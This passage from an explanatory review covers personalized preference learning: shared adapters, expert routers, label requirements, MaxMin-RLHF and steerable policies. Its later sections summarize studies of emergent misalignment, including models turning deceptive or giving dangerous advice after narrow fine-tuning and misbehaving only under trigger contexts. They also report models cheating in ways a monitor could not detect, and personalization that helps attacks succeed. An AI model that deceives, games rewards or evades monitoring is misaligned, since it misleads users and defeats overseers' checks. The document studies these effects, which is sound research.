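| Adapters with a shared $B$ | $k(d_1/U+d_2)$ | 157,000 | 131,000 |
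| Six shared factors | $6(d_1/U+1)$ | 4,921 | 31 |

Sharing $B$ among five people reduces the requirement by 40%, but the reduction can never exceed half because $W_i$ is as large as $B$. With six shared factors, people have nearly all the parameters in common, so the requirement per person keeps falling as more people join.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five people who had labelled the most comparisons. Each contributed 5,373 comparisons for training. With Llama 3 8B, the shared adapters predicted 74.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.9% and 66.1%. The best versions of the method also beat a single adapter for everyone and a fully separate adapter for each person.

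These gains are small. With 6,190 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the researchers don't report repeated runs. Both of the best versions first trained one adapter on everybody's labels and only later gave each person their own part, so some of the improvement may come from a good common starting point. The experiment also doesn't show how well the method would work for people who have labelled only 50 comparisons.

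### Experts and a router

A mixture of experts has several subnetworks and a router that decides how much weight each one gets. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, applied this to comparisons between recordings of simulated robots. Their reward model has four experts on top of shared encoders. For a recording $s$, the score is

$$r(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(s)\,r_k(s),$$

where $r_k$ is the score from expert $k$ and $g_k$ is its weight. An extra penalty keeps the router from relying on one expert all the time.

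The researchers trained robots with the learned rewards and measured how well they walked or ran. With labels from 10 annotators, the four experts and a single encoder scored nearly the same. With 100 annotators and the same total number of comparisons, the experts scored 84.3 and the single encoder 77.4. The experts' score hardly changed as annotators were added, while the single encoder's fell steadily. Yuan and colleagues conclude that different experts learn different criteria.

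But the router's input is only the recording, so the model still predicts the same scores for a recording whoever judges it. The experts can help if people's criteria vary with the kind of recording.

Another experiment suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the four experts are more resistant to noise. When the researchers flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random, the four experts kept 88% of their original score and the single encoder kept 74%. Random flips don't reflect anyone's taste, so the advantage there must come from resistance to noise, which combining several subnetworks often improves. A fair test would compare the router with four experts that always have equal weight, or with a single encoder of the same total size.

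The robot's score comes from the simulator, not from the annotators, so it measures how well the model recovered a goal that people broadly shared.

### How many labels each design needs

Whether personal parameters help depends on how much people really differ and how many labels each of them has supplied. A standard large-sample estimate makes this more precise. Fitting $m$ parameters to $n$ labels adds about $m/(2n)$ to a logistic model's loss on new comparisons, because some of the fit is to noise. Suppose that knowing a person's taste perfectly would lower the loss by $g$, and that a design also adds $S$ shared parameters fitted to all $N$ comparisons. It should then beat a pooled model when

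$$g > \frac{m}{2n} + \frac{S}{2N}.$$

To estimate $g$, suppose the population is evenly split and each person picks their preferred kind of answer 80% of the time. At that rate, people would repeat their choices 68% of the time, as in the ChatGPT comparisons. A pooled model has a loss of 0.69 and a perfect personal model has a loss of 0.50, so $g$ is 0.19. If people divide like this on only 39% of comparisons, the share with diverging preferences in MultiPref, $g$ falls to 0.075.

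The table gives the number of labels per person at which $m/(2n)$ equals $g$, ignoring the cost of shared parameters.

| Personal parameters | Number | People differ on every comparison | People differ on 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight on a shared factor | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Six weights on shared factors | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| Head on BERT | 769 | 2,000 | 5,100 |
| Head on a 7-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | 10,600 | 27,200 |

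The experiments match these estimates reasonably well for small designs. PReF needed 10 to 20 answers per person. Separate heads for each annotator on BERT worked on the Gab Hate Corpus, where annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, but performed poorly on GoEmotions, where many had labelled fewer than 1,000.

The estimate is much too strict for adapters. Each person's part of a single adapted matrix has about 131,000 parameters, yet 5,373 comparisons per person were enough for a small gain. Training starts from a pretrained network and lasts only a few passes through the data, so most parameters can't move far enough to fit much noise. A penalty that keeps each head close to a common one would have a similar effect, so the heads would need fewer labels.

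The shared factors need data too. With 4,096 features, using six factors instead of one adds 20,480 shared weights, which would take 53,000 to 136,000 comparisons in total to learn. This estimate is probably also too high, since Shenfeld and colleagues learned useful factors from fewer than 8,400 simulated labels. But their simulated users differed in only seven ways, and real people's tastes may be harder to summarize.

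If 1,000 people have labelled 50 comparisons each, a developer should give each person a few weights at most. The same is true for Sara with 800 comparisons and David with 200, although two people are too few to learn the factors from, so the factors would have to come from other data. If 20 people have labelled 5,000 comparisons each, separate heads with a strong penalty or adapters with a shared part are worth testing. None of these experiments gives a good reason to train a full model for each person on a dataset of ordinary size.

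Groups have more data than individuals, but they may differ from each other much less than individuals do. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large one always prefer short answers, and everyone else always prefers long ones. Knowing someone's group then lowers the loss by only 0.02, while knowing the person would lower it by 0.69. By the same estimate, six weights per group would need about 150 labels from each group, which is easy to collect, but a head with 4,096 weights would need about 102,000. Clusters based on agreement could separate tastes better than demographic groups do, but the developer can find such clusters only if people have judged enough of the same comparisons.

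## Separate parameters and a single set of values

Even if separate heads predict Sara's and David's preferences perfectly, the developer still needs a rule for turning the heads' two scores into one answer about sleep, or a way to give different people different answers.

### From several rewards to one response

Suppose 70% of users share Sara's taste and 30% share David's. Each group has its own reward model, which gives the scores below to three answers.

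| Answer | Sara's group | David's group | Average | Lowest | Soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Long | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 8.8 |

The average, weighted by group size, favours the short answer, as does the Borda count that pooled training follows. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximizing the lowest group reward instead, which favours the medium answer. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, combine the rewards $r_k$ of several expert policies with weights $w_k$ into a soft maximum:

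$$r = \log \sum_k w_k\, e^{r_k}.$$

This rule rewards an answer that at least one group loves, so it ranks the medium answer last. A policy that takes the weights as input can give Sara's group the short answer and David's group the long one, so it doesn't have to choose one answer for both.

The rules also depend on how the developer sets each group's scale. Adding 10 to all of David's scores changes none of the predicted choices, and the average still favours the short answer. But MaxMin now favours it too, because it gives both groups 10. MaxMin therefore needs a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the original model.

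Multiplying David's scores by three raises the average for the medium answer to 9.6, above the short answer's 7. In the Bradley-Terry model, larger score differences mean that people choose more consistently. A group that chooses more consistently would therefore have more weight in the average, whether or not its members care more about the outcome.

MaxMin does not take group size into account, so the medium answer would still win if David's group were only 1% of users. With the usual penalty at $\beta=1$ and a reference model that produces each answer equally often, maximizing the average reward gives a policy that produces the short answer 72% of the time. The MaxMin policy produces the medium answer 58% of the time and each of the others 21%, just as if the developer had averaged the two rewards with equal weights. If a policy can assign any probabilities to its responses, the MaxMin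 policy is always the best one for some weighted average of the groups' rewards. With MaxMin, the developer therefore chooses a principle about who deserves priority instead of choosing the weights.

### MaxMin-RLHF and its impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their rule with a theorem about training on a single pooled reward. For group $u$, the gap is the difference between the value of the group's own best policy and that of the pooled policy, both measured by the group's true reward. The theorem has the form

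$$\text{gap}_u \ge C\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u),$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, and $C$ depends on the features and the strength of the penalty. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the difference between their probabilities of picking a given response.

The last two factors follow from simple arithmetic. If Sara's group picks the short answer 90% of the time and David's group picks it 10% of the time, the pooled model learns to pick it $0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.1=66\%$ of the time. This is 24 points off for Sara's group and 56 points off for David's. Each group's error is $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, the gap between the two groups times the other group's share, so the smaller group has the larger error.

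With more than two groups, the theorem covers only those with unusual tastes. If three equally large groups pick the short answer 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, the pooled model predicts 50%, which is correct for the middle group. The published bound also seems too strong. Its proof sketch squares the difference between the rewards, so the bound would contain the square of $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, which gives a weaker guarantee for groups that differ only a little.

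No single policy can be best for two groups that want different things, so MaxMin does not close the gap, although the word "impossibility" could suggest that it does. It only divides the loss differently between the groups. In the example, MaxMin gives each group 6, where its favourite answer would give 10.

The method assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. It doesn't require knowing in advance who belongs to which group. With 60 users simulated by GPT-4, it put every user in the correct group after four rounds.

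Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on different mixes of the two simulated groups. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy was 66.8% for one and 70.4% for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the first and 42.0% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained policy's responses over those of the original 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are averages over three pairs of groups.

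| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin did best for both groups, but its reward models were trained on equally large groups. The fair comparison is therefore with the single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix, which MaxMin beat by 1.4 and 4.3 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so these differences could be due to chance. *SharedRep-RLHF* later found that MaxMin serves small groups poorly when they supply few comparisons.

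### A policy with adjustable weights

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, built a policy that takes the weights as input. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the language model and adds one low-rank adapter per objective. For weights $\lambda_t$ that add up to 1, each adapted layer becomes

$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_t \lambda_t B_t A_t,$$

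where $W_0$ is the original layer, $B_tA_t$ is the adapter for objective $t$, $r$ is its rank and $\alpha$ sets its strength. At each training step, the algorithm draws a set of weights and uses it both to mix the adapters and to weight the rewards. Every mixture therefore trains on the goal it is meant to serve. Afterwards a user can change the weights without further training.

The main test used helpfulness and harmlessness. With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, moving the weight from one objective to the other changed average helpfulness by 1.93 points. Stating the weights in the prompt instead changed that average by only 0.30 points. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for a policy trained only for that balance. LambdaMix needed 32,000 sampled responses for all weightings, while five separately trained policies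 needed 160,000.

Mixing the adapters did not by itself produce the full range of helpfulness. The range shrank to 0.12 when the researchers varied the mixture during training but kept the reward weights equal, and it was 0.14 when they varied only the reward weights.

A method's hypervolume is the area of score pairs that its settings match or beat. LambdaMix had the largest hypervolume on all three Qwen models, both for helpfulness and harmlessness and for a task combining mathematics with formatting instructions. On Olmo 3 7B, a router that chooses among separately trained adapters had a larger hypervolume than LambdaMix on both tasks.

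Karouzos and Aletras tested two objectives, not two groups of people. The same design could use one reward for Sara's group and another for David's, but someone would still have to set the weights for a new user or for an answer that everyone will read. Users could also abuse control over the weights. The researchers warn that lowering the weight on harmlessness may produce harmful responses and recommend restricting the available settings.

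### How training in one context changes behaviour in others

A model can give Sara short answers and David long ones and still be consistent, because both follow the principle of matching the length people want. Consistency becomes a problem when training on one kind of question changes how the model answers others. A gradient step on Sara's comparisons changes David's loss through the same mechanism, but a change that spreads across kinds of questions can affect honesty or safety.

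The best-known case is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching, did not have this effect.

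Other researchers have reproduced the result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured increases in GPT-4o of 23.1 points in deception and 13.4 points on a broader test of misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones.

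Good dispositions can also spread from one domain to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The statistical tests cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so repeating the training would make the result more secure.

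A value's written description gives little indication of how training a model on it will affect the model's other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and tested each model on 66 values. They measured each effect as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. For example, if a model acts fairly in 40% of dilemmas before training on honesty and 55% afterwards, training has closed a quarter of the gap in fairness. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted these effects (correlation 0.05). The similarity between the network activity associated with acting on each value predicted them better (0.45).

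Some of the measured spread is unrelated to the value being trained. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on neutral data shifted its traits about half as much as training on a different trait typically did. *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models' values drifted after training on mathematics, medicine and law. Experiments without a neutral control may therefore overstate how far a particular value spreads.

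Preference training may also matter less than the supervised fine-tuning before it. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning set a model's values early and that preference training then changed them little. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues did shift values with preference training, but they selected pairs in which one response followed the target value much more clearly than the other. Ordinary comparisons, such as those about answer length, may have weaker effects.

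### One model can behave differently in different contexts

Sharing parameters doesn't guarantee one set of values. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. In another test, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers as Python code.

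The model doesn't need good examples to learn such a boundary. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on harmful medical advice, with an instruction to put each answer between special tags. After training, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned when the models were given that instruction, compared with 0% to 1.0% when they weren't. The separation was weaker when the training data was about finance, where 6.3% to 16.3% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction.

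A label identifying the annotator might have a similar effect without separate parameters. One model trained on both groups' comparisons, with the label attached to each, could keep David's preferences from affecting Sara's answers. But tests without the label could miss a harmful disposition that appears only when the label is present.

### Do separate adapters limit the spread?

If David and Sara have entirely separate adapters on a frozen model, David's labels cannot change Sara's answers, because they update no parameters that her answers depend on. Most designs for personal parameters share a layer, a set of factors or part of an adapter, so one person's labels may still change another's answers.

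The closest experiments separate wanted from unwanted behaviour within one training run. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter on the unwanted trait. They keep it attached but frozen while a new adapter learns the actual task, then discard the frozen one. In one test, they trained a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, so that it would learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The method reduced misalignment more than the usual alternative, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompt, and the model used French about as often.

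An adapter with random weights had no such effect, so the benefit depended on what the discarded adapter had learned. On average across nine tests, the family of methods gave the best trade-offs between wanted and unwanted traits, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) train two adapters at the same time in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. When an automatic monitor catches the model cheating, only one adapter learns from that attempt, and the researchers delete that adapter after training. They tested the method on arithmetic puzzles with three ways to cheat, only one of which the monitor could detect. When they instead penalized detected cheating, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. Training both adapters on everything and then deleting one left cheating at about 22%. Training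 only one adapter on the detected cases and then deleting it brought cheating close to zero, including the kinds the monitor couldn't detect.

These results show that separate adapters can confine a disposition, but both methods discard the adapter that contains it, whereas a personalized service would keep using David's adapter. An adapter can also spread misalignment across the topics it handles. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that training an adapter on insecure code caused broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, while updating the whole network did not.

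Changing the gradients may not be a substitute for separating parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed the part of each update that pointed along directions associated with misalignment, much as PCGrad removes a conflicting component. Broad misalignment was 26.6% with this correction and 26.7% without it.

No published study appears to have kept a separate adapter for each group and measured how far dispositions spread between groups. Researchers could build such a study from existing parts. One group's medical comparisons would favour reckless advice, and the other's would favour careful advice. They would then train a pooled model, adapters with a shared part and fully separate adapters, and test the careful group's model on law, finance and honesty. They would also test the reckless group's model, because separation might protect the careful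 group from reckless advice but also keep the reckless group's model from learning caution.

### Pluralism, personalization and written principles

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect many people's values. It can present the range of reasonable answers in one response, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a population would. For the question about sleep, the model could offer a short summary followed by details, ask Sara and David what they want, or give the short answer 70% of the time, which can match the population's preferences and still be unhelpful to David.

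*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) supports adapting to each user and context, and suggests adapters for different groups. It warns that the same methods could favour flattery over truth or help malicious users get around safety limits. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) accept personalization only within limits that society sets. Users could then choose the tone or length of an answer, but not remove a legal or safety restriction.

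This position works only if the limits hold for every user, and there is evidence that they may not. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that giving assistants harmless memories of a user made attacks succeed more often in most categories of harm. The quality of personalization also varies between users. The models in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adapted more easily to people who put others first than to people who value their own success. A developer would have to test both the common limits and the quality of personalization for each kind of profile, not only for the default model.

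OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published documents that set out how each company's models should behave. The public can criticize a written target in a way it can't criticize the average of thousands of comparisons. A coherent set of principles may also help training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that models trained on values with similar internal representations tended to resist hostile prompts better. But a coherent target can still be a bad one, and the same paper notes that companies settle many of its details through internal discussion.

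Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to adding up preferences at all. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that an assistant should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on. An assistant that gives health advice might then always say when to see a clinician, even if most users prefer answers without that advice. Sara and David could still choose how long the rest of the answer should be. A developer could put such standards into shared parameters or into every adapter, so this view doesn't favour either design.

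Part of the dispute is factual. Experiments can show whether one group's labels affect another group's answers, whether a safety limit holds at every setting of the weights, and whether one written target makes a model more reliable than several. They can't determine how much a group's size should count, whether people who choose consistently deserve more influence, or who should write the limits.
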